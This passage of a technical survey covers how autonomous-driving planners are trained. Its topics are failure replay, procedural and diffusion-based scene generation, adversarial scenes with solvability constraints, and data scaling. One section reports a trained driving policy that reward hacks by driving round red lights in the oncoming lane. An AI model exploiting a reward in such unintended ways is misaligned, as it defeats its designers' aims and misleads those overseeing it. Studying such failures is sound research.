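| CounterPlay, always restarting 3 seconds before the failure | 65.21 |
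| CounterPlay, always restarting 5 seconds before the failure | 64.58 |
| CounterPlay with only the aggressive style | 65.75 |
| CounterPlay without the second check | 66.20 |
| Full CounterPlay | 66.61 |

For a policy with this much training, choosing scenes by learnability or restarting just before a failure made practically no difference. The savings in CL4AD came from early training, so they don't contradict this result. A policy that always waits at a particular merge will probably wait again, however often training returns it there. CounterPlay's gain came mainly from trying another style, although the restart point mattered too. Using the value function to choose the restart point was only 1.4 points better than always going back three seconds, so the simpler rule might be good enough.

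Since style matters, the original policy may have scored poorly because it was too cautious. When Wei and colleagues set it to its aggressive style, its score rose from 58.53 to 69.85 without further training. This is higher than CounterPlay's 66.61 in the normal style, but the aggressive policy caused collisions in 4.4% of runs, compared with 2.6% for CounterPlay. The fairest comparison sets both to the aggressive style. CounterPlay then scored 73.60, about four points more than the original policy, and caused collisions in 1.9% of runs, less than half the original policy's rate.

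In the normal style, more self-play reduced at-fault collisions to 2.2%, slightly further than CounterPlay did. CounterPlay's higher score came mostly from completing more tasks. It solved 46% of the cases in which the original policy ran out of time, compared with 5% for more self-play. It failed in about 5% of the cases that the original policy had completed, compared with about 4% for more self-play.

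The check for harm to others covers only collisions and leaving the road, so a retry can pass even if it forces another car to brake hard or miss its turn. The other cars in a retry run the same policy as the car being corrected, so an aggressive retry may succeed only because they share its habits, and rerunning it with new random choices will not reveal this. The gains among IDM, SMART and replayed cars suggest that this did not undermine the result, but the study did not measure how the other vehicles fared after training. It also applied the method to only one original policy and a fixed set of five styles.

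Neither CL4AD nor CounterPlay has controlled a vehicle among real people. CL4AD's main tests used self-play traffic, and CounterPlay's eight kinds of traffic were all simulated. A useful next test would put the trained planners in a driving simulator with human drivers and record how often those drivers have to brake or give up their right of way, as well as how often the planner succeeds. Both methods also take their scenes from Waymo's recordings. They can return to a recorded merge more often or try it in another style, but they don't add a car to it or move one closer. Koprulu and colleagues suggest changing the starting positions, speeds and goals in high-scoring scenes as a next step for CL4AD.

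## Generating traffic scenes that the recorded data lacks

Engineers can add scenes missing from the recordings by placing road users according to rules, sampling scenes from a model trained on the recordings, or searching for scenes in which the current planner fails. Writing the rules requires the engineer to know what makes a scene useful. Sampling from a trained model requires recordings with enough examples of the situations that matter. Searching for failures helps only if the planner can learn from those scenes.

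### Placing road users by rule

*Procedural generation* means that a program builds each scene, drawing the details at random within limits that an engineer sets. Sisask and colleagues used it to train a self-play policy for Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real automated car. Their map covers 436 kilometres of lanes. At the start of each episode, the program

- picks a square of the map measuring 200 by 200 metres
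- places 32 vehicles in it at random, at least 15 metres apart, with sizes from a bicycle to a bus
- parks 10% of them at the roadside and points the rest along their lanes at a low random speed
- gives each vehicle a route of up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart
- adds up to 48 more stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths.

All traffic lights are off in half of the episodes. In the other half, each light changes at random intervals of half a second to ten seconds.

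The program also varies the physics. Each vehicle gets its own tyre grip, and its steering and acceleration respond up to 10% more or less strongly than the policy commands. The policy does not observe these values, so it has to correct for them as it drives. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond differently from those in the training simulator. Varying the physics broadens the physical dynamics f in the rollout formula, while the placement rule broadens only the starting states ρ.

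The placement rule also omits some starting conditions. Every moving car starts slowly, so no episode begins with an oncoming car 60 metres away travelling at 12 metres per second. That encounter arises only if two cars speed up and happen to reach the intersection at the right moments. This probably happens often with 32 vehicles in a small area and episodes of 20 to 40 seconds, but the engineer does not control the frequency.

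### Failures of coverage and failures of reward

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks, which scored about 30 out of 100 on a set of CARLA test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They then watched recordings of failures to find out why. The table sorts the main failures by what would probably fix them.

| Failure | Probable cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops halfway through a tight turn that it has room to complete | The Tartu map lacks turns like those in CARLA | More varied road layouts |
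| Pulls out to pass a car, meets oncoming traffic, and neither driver resolves the standoff | Cars in training cooperate | Less cooperative traffic |
| Avoids a red light by driving round it in the oncoming lane | The penalty applies only to the line across its own lane | A different penalty |
| Ignores stop signs when nobody is coming | The reward includes nothing for stopping | A different reward |
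| Has crossed the line but is still entering the intersection when the light turns red | CARLA's rule is stricter than the one in training | The same rule in both |

Only the failures on tight turns are due to gaps in coverage, meaning missing starting states and maps. Even on those turns, the comparison favors Gigaflow because it trained on variants of CARLA's own roads.

The detour round the red light is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this detour and 84% to the difference between the two rules. Adding more red lights to training would only give the policy more practice at the detour. A penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red would remove the incentive. It is unclear why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, since its penalty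 seems to have been very similar.

A test on the Tartu map shows how good coverage can hide a missing reward. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line, in which the two would have collided if both had kept their speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the policy, the order of passing changed in only one encounter. The policy had evidently trained on enough such conflicts to resolve them, but its reward did not depend on who had priority. This is harmless when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

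### TerraZero

*TerraZero*, from the company Applied Intuition, takes only the maps from recorded data and generates everything else. Its default placement rule resembles the one for Tartu. Cars start at low speed, on a lane, without touching anything, and with a reachable goal. The program can put more cars in a scene than the recording contained. It also scales each car's responsiveness and top speed by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Unlike the Tartu policy, the planner observes these factors and can adapt to them directly.

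The program mainly adds scripted hazards. It closes lanes with traffic cones, arranges crashed cars in rear-end pile-ups or side-on collisions, parks buses at the kerb and sends pedestrians across the road away from crosswalks. Some of the other cars follow IDM or a planner similar to PDM, so the cars being trained don't interact only with copies of themselves.

The resulting planner scored 94.19 on nuPlan's standard scenes, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow and 92.13 for PDM. The gap was much wider on interPlan, which changes recorded scenes to include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and dense lane changes. The planner scored 70.87 there, compared with 42 for PDM and 63.66 for the best earlier planner, an extended version of PDM that considers 60 candidate trajectories. The researchers used the same trained network on both benchmarks but set its driving-style inputs for each.

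*TerraZero* credits the procedural hazards for the interPlan result and notes that the test scenes resemble situations from training. That explanation is plausible. The generator and interPlan both include construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, so the score is good evidence that a planner can learn to handle hazards that engineers have thought of, but much weaker evidence that it can handle others. The paper does not compare this planner with one trained without the hazards, so we cannot tell how much they contributed to the score.

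Another experiment in the paper suggests that the choice of maps matters less than one might expect. The researchers trained policies on different collections of maps and tested each policy on the other collections. A policy trained on five synthetic CARLA towns came within 0.011 of the best average score for realism and within 0.018 of the best for safety, on scales from 0 to 1. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, a policy trained only on US cities scored 0.747 for realism, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. However, each score comes from only about 100 scenes, and the other cars in the safety test replayed their recordings. The Tartu policy's trouble with tight turns also suggests that some layouts need to be in the training maps.

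### SHRED

*SHRED* uses the same simulator but trains pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars, so each kind of road user needs its own placement rule. Cars and cyclists start on lanes, with the cars turned up to 25 degrees away from the lane direction. Pedestrians start on crosswalks or at the edge of the road and get a goal 10 to 30 metres away. The program discards any position that would cause a collision and tries again, up to 100 times. A road user that reaches its goal gets a new one, so an episode can contain more interactions than a short recording.

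The researchers tested the effect of random starts and goals by training a version without them. It scored 0.711 for realism, compared with 0.721 for the full method. Cars accounted for most of the difference (0.725 compared with 0.742), while cyclists were very slightly more realistic without random placement. This is a rare direct test of random placement, and the effect is small. However, the test does not separate the effect of starts from that of goals, and it measures resemblance to recorded traffic, which may have little to do with how well a planner handles a difficult merge.

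For planning, *SHRED* compares its full method with a version in which only the cars learn. The next table adds the planner from *TerraZero*, which is missing from the paper's main comparison.

| Planner | Other road users during training | interPlan, 80 scenes | interPlan, 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SHRED* | Cars, pedestrians and cyclists that learn | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| *SHRED*, cars only | Cars that learn, scripted pedestrians, no cyclists | 54.19 | 66.65 |
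| *TerraZero* | Cars that learn, scripted cars, pedestrians and obstacles | 70.87 | 71.31 |

Training with pedestrians and cyclists that learn raised the score by 13 points on the small set of 80 scenes but by only 3.5 on the large one. The researchers say this is because the small set concentrates on difficult interactions. If the large set includes those 80 scenes and counts every scene equally, the gain on its other 255 scenes was about 0.4 points, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the 80. *TerraZero* scored higher on both sets with scripted pedestrians, so a planner can do well on interPlan without pedestrians that learn. The planners also differ in their networks and rewards, so this comparison does not show that scripted pedestrians are better.

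Random placement still leaves out some useful starts. *TerraZero* never places a car inside an intersection with traffic lights, so no episode begins with the ego vehicle partway through a left turn there. According to the paper, random placement would also rarely put a car in a merge lane at highway speed, a situation that recordings routinely include. The simulator can therefore start some episodes from recorded positions and let the policy drive from there. None of the reported policies used this option, so its value is unknown.

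### Procedural scenes for robot arms

The problem is simpler for a robot arm, because the shelves and boxes around it usually stand still. Dalal, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained *Neural MP*, a general planner for robot arms, entirely on generated scenes. Their program combined shelves, cabinets and other furniture of random dimensions with models of everyday objects. It then sampled pairs of starting and goal positions, including many with the hand in a tight space such as the inside of a shelf. Random positions in open space would mostly have given easy tasks.

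A conventional planner, too slow for everyday use, computed a path for each pair, and a network learned to imitate these paths. On the real robot, the network generates several paths, and the program picks the one least likely to hit anything. The team tested it on 64 real tasks in four environments, with obstacles and arrangements absent from the training data. Its success rate was 23 percentage points higher than a leading sampling-based planner's, 17 points higher than an optimisation-based planner's and 79 points higher than an earlier learned planner's.

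Transfer from generated scenes to real ones worked well here, partly because the generator only had to produce accurate shapes and, unlike a traffic simulator, did not have to predict how anything would react.

### Learning to propose scenes from recordings

A placement rule can produce odd combinations, such as a bus driving slowly on a narrow residential street with no other traffic. Learned generators imitate recorded scenes to avoid this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes SceneGen, which adds road users to a map one at a time, generating a type, position, size and velocity for each that fit the scene so far.

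Many newer generators use *diffusion*, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the program mixes random noise into a recorded scene:

noisy scene = √ᾱ × scene + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε

Here ε is the noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy scene. To make a new scene, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step until plausible positions and speeds remain.

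In *Scenario Dreamer*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2025) used diffusion to generate the road as well as the traffic. They point out that public simulators based on Waymo's motion dataset cover only 1,750 kilometres of distinct road, and that most recordings last less than 30 seconds. Their generator first draws the number of lanes and road users from the statistics of the training set, then fills in a 64-by-64-metre square around the ego vehicle in 100 diffusion steps. It can extend the road with new pieces that fit the existing road, so a simulated drive can go on indefinitely. A separate learned model controls the other road users.

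The square reaches only 32 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. In the left-turn example, the critical oncoming car is about 60 metres away, so the generator has to extend the scene before it can include that car.

Rowe and colleagues found that planners trained by reinforcement learning had more difficulty in these generated environments than in ordinary recorded ones, especially on long drives and among aggressive traffic. The generated scenes are therefore a harder test, but they may or may not be better training material, since a scene can be hard because it is instructive or because it is unrealistic.

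### Why learned generators favour common scenes

The training loss of a learned generator is an average over recorded scenes. If a certain kind of left turn makes up 0.1% of the recordings, it contributes only about 0.1% of the loss, so errors on that turn have little effect on training. Even a perfect generator would reproduce the recorded proportions and produce 1,000 such turns in a million scenes. They would be new examples, perhaps on new roads, but the engineer would still have to oversample them. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this imbalance between ordinary and dangerous events as a common limitation of generators that learn from recordings.

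The usual measures of quality also favor scenes that resemble the recorded data. *Top-down Traffic Scenario Generation via Joint Initial-Goal Diffusion and Trajectory Infilling* (Lee, Pant and Fischmeister, 2026) presents a generator meant to match the distribution of scenes in the Argoverse 2 dataset. Compared with the next-best generator, it reduced the distance between generated and recorded speeds by 55.3% and the off-road rate by 2.8%. A generator that deliberately produced more of the rare speeds would score worse on the speed measure, even if a planner learned more from its scenes.

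TrafficDiffuser makes it easier to find interactions among the generated scenes. It generates each road user's starting position and destination together, and a second network then fills in the path between them by predicting how far the road user will be from a straight line at each moment. With earlier generators, an engineer might not be able to tell whether a car waiting in the middle of an intersection was about to turn left or go straight. With TrafficDiffuser, the engineer could see the intended turn from the destination and discard scenes without conflicting routes before simulating any of them.

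Engineers can also steer a generator away from common scenes. Rowe and colleagues let the user control how crowded a scene is by setting the number of lanes and road users. Lee and colleagues describe *guidance*, which adjusts each step of noise removal to reduce a quantity the user chooses. For the left turn, this quantity could be the gap between the times when two cars would reach the point where their paths cross. Strong guidance moves the result away from the scenes the network learned from, so the result is less certain to be realistic.

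### Searching for scenes in which the planner fails

*Adversarial* generation uses the planner itself to decide which scenes to make. A generator g takes a recorded scene x and changes it, usually by giving one of the other cars a more dangerous path. If R is the total reward that policy π earns in the changed scene, training tries to solve

max over π of [ min over g of the average of R(π, g(x)) ]

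The generator searches for the changes to a traffic scene that most degrade the planner's driving, and the planner learns to perform as well as possible despite them. In principle, this concentrates training on the planner's current weaknesses without requiring a list of hazards.

However, the lowest rewards come from crashes that no planner could avoid. In the left-turn example, the planner earns one point for turning at once safely, earns half a point for waiting and loses 20 points for crashing. Suppose the generator can choose between two oncoming drivers. One brakes late, and the planner crashes in half of its attempts, for an average of −9.5. The other swerves into the ego vehicle whatever the planner does, for an average of −20. The generator selects the second driver because the average reward is lower, although a planner learns nothing from a crash that it can never avoid.

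Such attacks can also make a planner much too cautious. Suppose the swerving driver attacks only cars that enter the intersection, and the planner cannot recognise this driver in advance. With these rewards, if more than 2.4% of turns end in a crash, waiting is better than turning and the planner learns never to turn. Mei and colleagues describe both effects and add that too many impossible scenes can make training collapse.

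STRIVE (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) included an early safeguard against scenes with unavoidable crashes. It searches for collisions with the planner, using a learned traffic model to keep the other cars' movements plausible. It then searches for a path that the ego vehicle could have taken to avoid the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scene as useless for improving the planner. Because this check runs after generation, STRIVE may spend much of its time generating scenes that it then discards.

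### AlignADV and the solvability constraint

AlignADV, the method of Mei and colleagues, trains the generator to avoid impossible scenes in the first place. The generator may make a scene as hard as it likes for the current planner, provided that

max over all policies π′ of R(π′, g(x)) ≥ δ

At least one policy must be able to earn the minimum acceptable reward δ in the scene. Nobody can try every policy, so the researchers test a single rule-based expert instead. They call a scene solvable if the expert completes at least 85% of its route without a collision.

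The generator starts as an ordinary motion-prediction network that proposes 32 possible paths for one of the other cars. The expert drives against each path, which sorts the 32 into solvable and unsolvable ones. The researchers then form pairs with one path of each kind and train the generator with *direct preference optimisation*, a method that also serves to train chatbots on human preferences. For a solvable path w and an unsolvable path l, the loss is

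−log σ( β × [ log(G(w) / G₀(w)) − log(G(l) / G₀(l)) ] )

where G is the probability that the generator now gives a path, G₀ is the probability before this training, β is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the solvable path becomes more likely and the unsolvable one less likely, relative to where they started. If the expert crashes against all 32 paths, the method prefers those that let it get further first.

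This training cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20. The reported percentages imply about 15,360 paths in total, or 32 for each of the study's 480 Waymo scenes. The remaining paths were as dangerous as before, with an average shortest time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after training. Unsolvable paths made up 4% of the original proposals, but their share of the scenes used in training may have been much higher, because an adversarial method picks the proposal most likely to cause a crash.

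The expert does not reliably identify which scenes are solvable. It brakes for a threat from the front or side, speeds up for one from behind if the road ahead is clear, and otherwise follows its lane. Because it never swerves, it can fail in a scene that a better driver would survive by steering. It is also given the exact future path of every other vehicle. It may therefore avoid a crash when a car cuts in without warning, because it started braking before the cut-in was visible. An ordinary planner would have no reason to brake that early and could not avoid the crash. Mei and colleagues suggest using several more capable experts, which would help with the first problem, but would help with the second only if those experts had to drive without being given the future paths.

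### Predicting what the current planner can handle

AlignADV also chooses which scenes to use as the planner improves. Running the current policy in every scene would be slow, so a separate network predicts whether the policy would succeed. One input is a *behavioural fingerprint*, a list of the steering and acceleration commands that the policy gives in 149 fixed test situations. The network also receives the actions the policy would take at 20 moments saved from an earlier run of the scene, along with several value functions' ratings of those actions.

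The predictions were right in 73% of cases. In the tenth of cases where the network was most confident that the policy would fail, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. Without the fingerprint, this figure was 87.4%, so most of the useful information comes from the saved moments and the value functions.

Training then draws each scene with a weight of 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of success. A scene with p = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.95, whereas a learnability score would put it near the bottom. This rule depends on the solvability training, because favouring scenes that the planner nearly always fails would be a poor idea if many of them were impossible. The share of episodes that get a new adversarial path rises from zero at the start to 90% halfway through training.

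The table compares policies after a million training steps, on 98 test scenes with either recorded or adversarial traffic. CAT is an earlier adversarial method without a solvability constraint.

| Training scenes | Choice of scenes | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Steps to bring crashes below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | Random | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% | Not reached |
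| CAT | Random | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% | 950,002 |
| Solvable | Random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% | 692,842 |
| Solvable | Fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 35.5% | 74.5% | 876,497 |
| Solvable | Past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 77.1% | 913,249 |
| Solvable | Predicted success (AlignADV) | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% | 564,274 |

AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%. Training on solvable scenes chosen at random needed 27.1% fewer steps than CAT. Choosing scenes by a fixed difficulty score or by past results was slower than choosing at random and left the final crash rate in recorded traffic almost unchanged, so predicting the planner's current ability seems to matter.

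The 40.6% saving depends heavily on the target. CAT finished training with a crash rate of 15.95%, so it only just reached the 16% threshold, near the end of the run. The saving was smaller for other targets: 32.1% for completing three quarters of the route, and 30.9% for crashes in adversarial traffic. The step counts also exclude preparation. Before training begins, AlignADV needs the expert's test drives, two trained expert policies, and many runs by policies saved at different stages of earlier training to teach the prediction network. A team that trains many planners could spread this work across them, but for a single planner it might cancel the saving.

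The experiment also gives little evidence for the theory that unsolvable crashes make a policy too cautious, since CAT's policy completed more of its route than the one trained only on recorded scenes. The crash rates of CAT and of training on randomly selected solvable scenes differ by only about one of the 98 test scenes. The full method's improvement is larger and more convincing, although its policy still crashed in almost 12% of scenes with recorded traffic.

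*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) points out that adversarial generators have so far dealt almost entirely with vehicles that the planner can see. They rarely produce a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The Tartu policy likewise trained with perfect information about surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, and Sisask and colleagues conclude that training for real streets must include hidden road users and detection errors.

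## How planner performance depends on the number and variety of training scenarios

A training method is *data-efficient* if it reaches a given level of performance with less data than other methods. The data may be solved games, recorded scenes, simulator steps or hours of computing, and a method can use less of one by using more of another.

Suppose three methods produce equally safe planners. The first trains a planner to imitate the drivers in 10,000 recorded scenes. The second scores the same 10,000 scenes and trains a planner to imitate the drivers in only the 1,000 most useful. The third trains a planner in simulation on 1,000 scenes picked at random. The table uses invented prices of $1 per recorded scene and $2 per hour of computing.

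| Method | Scenes recorded | Simulator steps | Hours of computing | Total cost | Cost if the recordings already exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate everything | 10,000 | 0 | 20 | $10,040 | $40 |
| Imitate a chosen tenth | 10,000 | 0 | 8 | $10,016 | $16 |
| Simulate a random tenth | 1,000 | 100 million | 100 | $1,200 | $200 |

Simulation is by far the cheapest method when a team still has to record its scenes, but it is the most expensive once the scenes are recorded. Choosing a tenth of the scenes reduces computing but not recording, because the team has to record every scene before scoring it. This also applies to the planner that Bronstein and colleagues trained on a tenth of Waymo's clips.

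The same number of simulator steps can take very different amounts of computing time. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026, *DriveMLP*) rewrote a nuPlan simulator and cut the time per step from 366 milliseconds to 1.6. Their 100 million training steps would take about 10,000 hours in a single copy of the old simulator and 44 hours in a single copy of the new one.

### More scenes with the same amount of simulation

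Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, varied the number of Waymo scenes in self-play from 10 to 50,000. Every run had 20 billion steps in PufferDrive, or about 63 years of driving, so the steps per scene fell from two billion to 400,000 as the number of scenes grew. Because total practice was the same, any improvement comes from greater variety.

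A car earns one point for reaching its goal and loses one for colliding or leaving the road. This reward does not favour driving like a person, so the researchers add an *anchor*, as NOMAD and SPACeR do. They first train a small network to imitate recorded drivers and freeze it. During self-play, they add this penalty to the training loss:

λ × average of D(τ, π) over the states that the policy reaches

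Here τ is the anchor's distribution of actions, π is the policy's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is large when the policy rarely chooses actions that the anchor considers likely. Suppose the anchor would brake at a merge with probability 0.8 and the policy brakes with probability 0.1. If these are the only two options, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.36

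With λ set to 0.075, this state contributes a penalty of about 0.10, which is small enough for the policy to depart from the anchor where doing so earns sufficient extra reward.

The table shows scores among IDM cars on 200 test scenes, which the team selected from 10,000 because their recorded paths crossed most often. The score is the share of runs in which the planner's car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

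| Scenes in self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.296 | 0.432 | 0.371 |
| 100 | 0.577 | 0.661 | 0.629 |
| 1,000 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.873 |
| 50,000 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.890 |

In training without human driving, increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 1,000 cut the failure rate from 70% to 16%. Increasing it further to 50,000 cut the failure rate only to 11%.

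Human driving helped most when there were few scenes, but three hours of it did worse than 30 minutes with 10, 100 and 10,000 scenes. With 50,000 scenes, neither 30 minutes nor three hours raised the score, and 30 hours raised it only slightly, to 0.908. The researchers list a single random seed for training, and each score comes from only 200 different scenes, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The drop from 0.432 to 0.371 is larger, and the researchers do not explain it. The three-hour anchor drove better than the 30-minute anchor when each was tested alone.

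The benefit of anchoring is clearer when the other cars replay their recordings. On 10,000 random test scenes, a policy trained without human driving caused a collision in 2.1% of runs. Thirty minutes of human driving lowered this to 0.7%, and three hours to 0.6%. The collisions were also less severe, with the share that changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23% to 2%. However, the car left the road in 1.4% of runs with the 30-minute anchor, compared with 0.6% without one.

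Some of this improvement may come from the test itself, because log replay favours a car that drives like the recorded driver. On the 200 interactive scenes, the 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among IDM cars.

The anchor seems to affect the policy's driving style more than its driving ability. On its own, the 30-minute anchor completed 37% of runs in replayed traffic without a failure, while the policy trained with it completed 97%. The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human driving data and did not rise further with more data.

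The 30 minutes cover only the driving that the anchor imitates. The maps, starting positions and goals for self-play come from up to 50,000 other nine-second recordings, or 125 hours of traffic. Thirty minutes of recordings would supply only 200 scenes. Based on the table, a team with only those scenes could expect a score between 0.66 and 0.86, unless it generated more itself.

### Variety in roads and in traffic behaviour

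Each Waymo scene has its own road layout, starting positions and goals, so the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues does not show which kind of variety matters. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested some kinds of variety separately in a highway simulator. It compared training in free-flowing traffic with training in targeted scenarios. For free-flowing traffic, a program drew the density and speeds at random. In each of the 24 types of targeted scenario, another car did something specific near the ego vehicle, such as braking or cutting in, with random timing and distances.

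The two training sets were almost the same size, with 834 free-flowing scenarios in one and 783 targeted scenarios in the other. The planner learned by reinforcement learning to score thousands of candidate trajectories and follow the best one.

| Training scenarios | Free-flowing tests: passed / collided | Targeted tests: passed / collided |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing | 78% / 20% | 70% / 18% |
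| Targeted | 90% / 9% | 87% / 3% |

Targeted training gave better results even in free-flowing traffic, which the other training set resembled more closely. However, the planner covered less distance there (a median of 172 metres compared with 229), so it may have been safer partly because it drove more slowly. Slower driving cannot be the whole explanation, because a second planner went further after targeted training and still had about half as many collisions.

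The targeted scenarios specify both where the other cars start and what they do next, so the result supports training on interactions but does not isolate the effect of the starting states.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues also trained planners on between 1% and 100% of the targeted scenarios, keeping the number of simulation steps constant. The pass rate and the distance covered levelled off quickly as the number of scenarios grew, while the safety metrics kept improving. A team that tracked only the pass rate could easily stop adding scenarios too soon.

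In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of scenarios constant and varied the roads, the behaviour of the other cars, or both. The planner collided in 7.0% of tests after training with varied roads, 2.2% with varied behaviour, and 2.6% with both. New roads may matter less for this planner than for most, because its candidate trajectories already follow the lanes on the map. A policy that outputs steering commands directly has more to learn from new roads, as the Tartu policy's trouble with tight turns shows.

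### Wider demonstrations or closed-loop training

A planner trained only by imitation depends on its demonstrations for variety. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, describes a policy first trained on about seven minutes of manual driving. It could follow the road but collided in roughly one run in ten. Kieto then collected hours of broader recordings and finally wrote a program to collect demonstrations systematically. For every starting point on a map, the program works out which turns are possible at the next junction and lets CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It keeps the recording only if the car made a manoeuvre the dataset still needs.

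The policy trained on 448 such recordings, totaling 3.3 hours, drove for hours without a collision on familiar and unfamiliar routes. It could also drive in a town that was absent from its training data. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the effect of variety, because the amount of driving and the collection method changed at the same time. The closed-loop results are Kieto's own observations, not logged measurements. The car was alone on the road, so the project provides no evidence about interaction with other road users.

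The program balanced the dataset's recordings by manoeuvre, but 89% of the training examples still show straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a left turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. The released policy's error on right turns was about twice its error on straight driving. To balance a dataset, engineers need to count the individual examples that the training loss averages over.

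DriveMLP gets its variety from simulation instead. The planner drives in log replay and earns more reward the closer it stays to the recorded driver's position and speed. Because it often drifts from the recorded path, it also learns from states that the recordings lack. Canevaro and colleagues also trained the same small network by behaviour cloning. On nuPlan's standard scenes, that version scored 54 with replayed traffic and 32 with IDM traffic, compared with 90 and 87 for the version trained in closed loop.

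Closed-loop training produced the better planner with fewer scenarios, about 270,000 compared with about a million for behaviour cloning. But it needed 100 million simulator steps and about 112 hours of GPU time, 4.7 times as much as behaviour cloning. Even with a larger network of 8.7 million parameters, behaviour cloning scored only 32 among IDM cars, while closed-loop training scored 82 with 112,000 parameters.

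Plain behaviour cloning is a weak baseline, however. Diffusion Planner, a much stronger imitation planner, scored 83 among IDM cars. Training it took about 240 hours on faster GPUs. After adjusting for GPU speed, the team estimates that DriveMLP used a third to a fifth as much computing. So closed-loop training takes more computing than imitation with the same network, but can take less than imitation with a network large enough to be competitive.

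DriveMLP did much worse on the 80 difficult interPlan scenes, where it scored 37. PLUTO without its rule-based refinement scored 49 on them. Training on ordinary recordings, even in closed loop, seems to prepare a planner poorly for scenes like these.

### What grows with data

Studies of *scaling laws* measure how performance changes as data, network size and computing grow. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo's researchers describe the prediction error with a formula first used for language models:

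L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training examples. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and examples, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. If the network is small, the second term dominates and more data barely reduces the error.

The researchers trained 84 networks with seven computing budgets to find the best way to divide each budget between network size and data. The best network size grew as the computing budget to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples grew as the budget to the power 0.44. With ten times the computing, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

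*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* reports that closed-loop failures fell along a power law as training compute increased, with signs of a floor. But the networks grew along with the data, so this result does not show what more data would achieve by itself. The floor could be the true limit of predictability or a result of the dataset. The 541 million training examples were cut from about 60 million recorded segments by moving a 16-second window forward 1.5 seconds at a time. Neighbouring examples therefore show mostly the same driving, and the dataset contains far fewer different encounters than examples.

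At the same computing budget, the best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and trained on correspondingly more data. The researchers suspect that a planner needs many examples because some kinds of driving appear so rarely, and suggest better sampling as one possible remedy.

Studies that vary only the data find diminishing returns at much smaller sizes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained planners on increasing numbers of Waymo scenes. Performance levelled off after about 20,000 scenes with imitation learning and had almost converged at 10,000 with reinforcement learning. *SimScale* (2025) likewise notes that earlier studies found diminishing gains as the number of recordings grew from thousands to millions.

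The point at which extra training scenes begin to help less depends on the planner. In closed-loop tests for *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), planners that output a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. A diffusion planner started out worse but improved steadily up to the largest dataset. One likely reason is that a single-path planner averages over drivers' different choices no matter how many recordings it has. A team whose planner has stopped improving should therefore check the planner's design before concluding that it has enough data.

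Jeon and colleagues also examined what the planners had learned by training simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal signals, where a nearby car would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the planners got better at ignoring distant cars, but before near-collisions, the signals about the dangerous car still often became accurate too late to help. Some planners even drove worse when the researchers removed other cars from the scene, which should have made driving easier. More scenes of the usual kind improved the average results but did not correct these faults.

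### When to buy more scenes and when to choose them

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, use diminishing returns to decide which recordings to add. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the available clips into groups, for example by city. It trains planners on small samples from each group and fits the curve

gain from n clips = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

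where a is the most that the group can add to the planner's score and τ (here a number of clips) sets how quickly its value runs out. MOSAIC then adds clips one at a time, always from the group with the highest predicted gain.

Suppose city A has a = 4 and τ = 500, while city B has a = 6 and τ = 3,000. City B can eventually add more points, but the first clip from A adds 4/500 = 0.008 points and the first from B adds 0.002. MOSAIC therefore takes about 690 clips from A before taking any from B. With a budget of 690 clips, taking them all from A adds 3.0 points, while splitting them equally between the cities adds 2.6.

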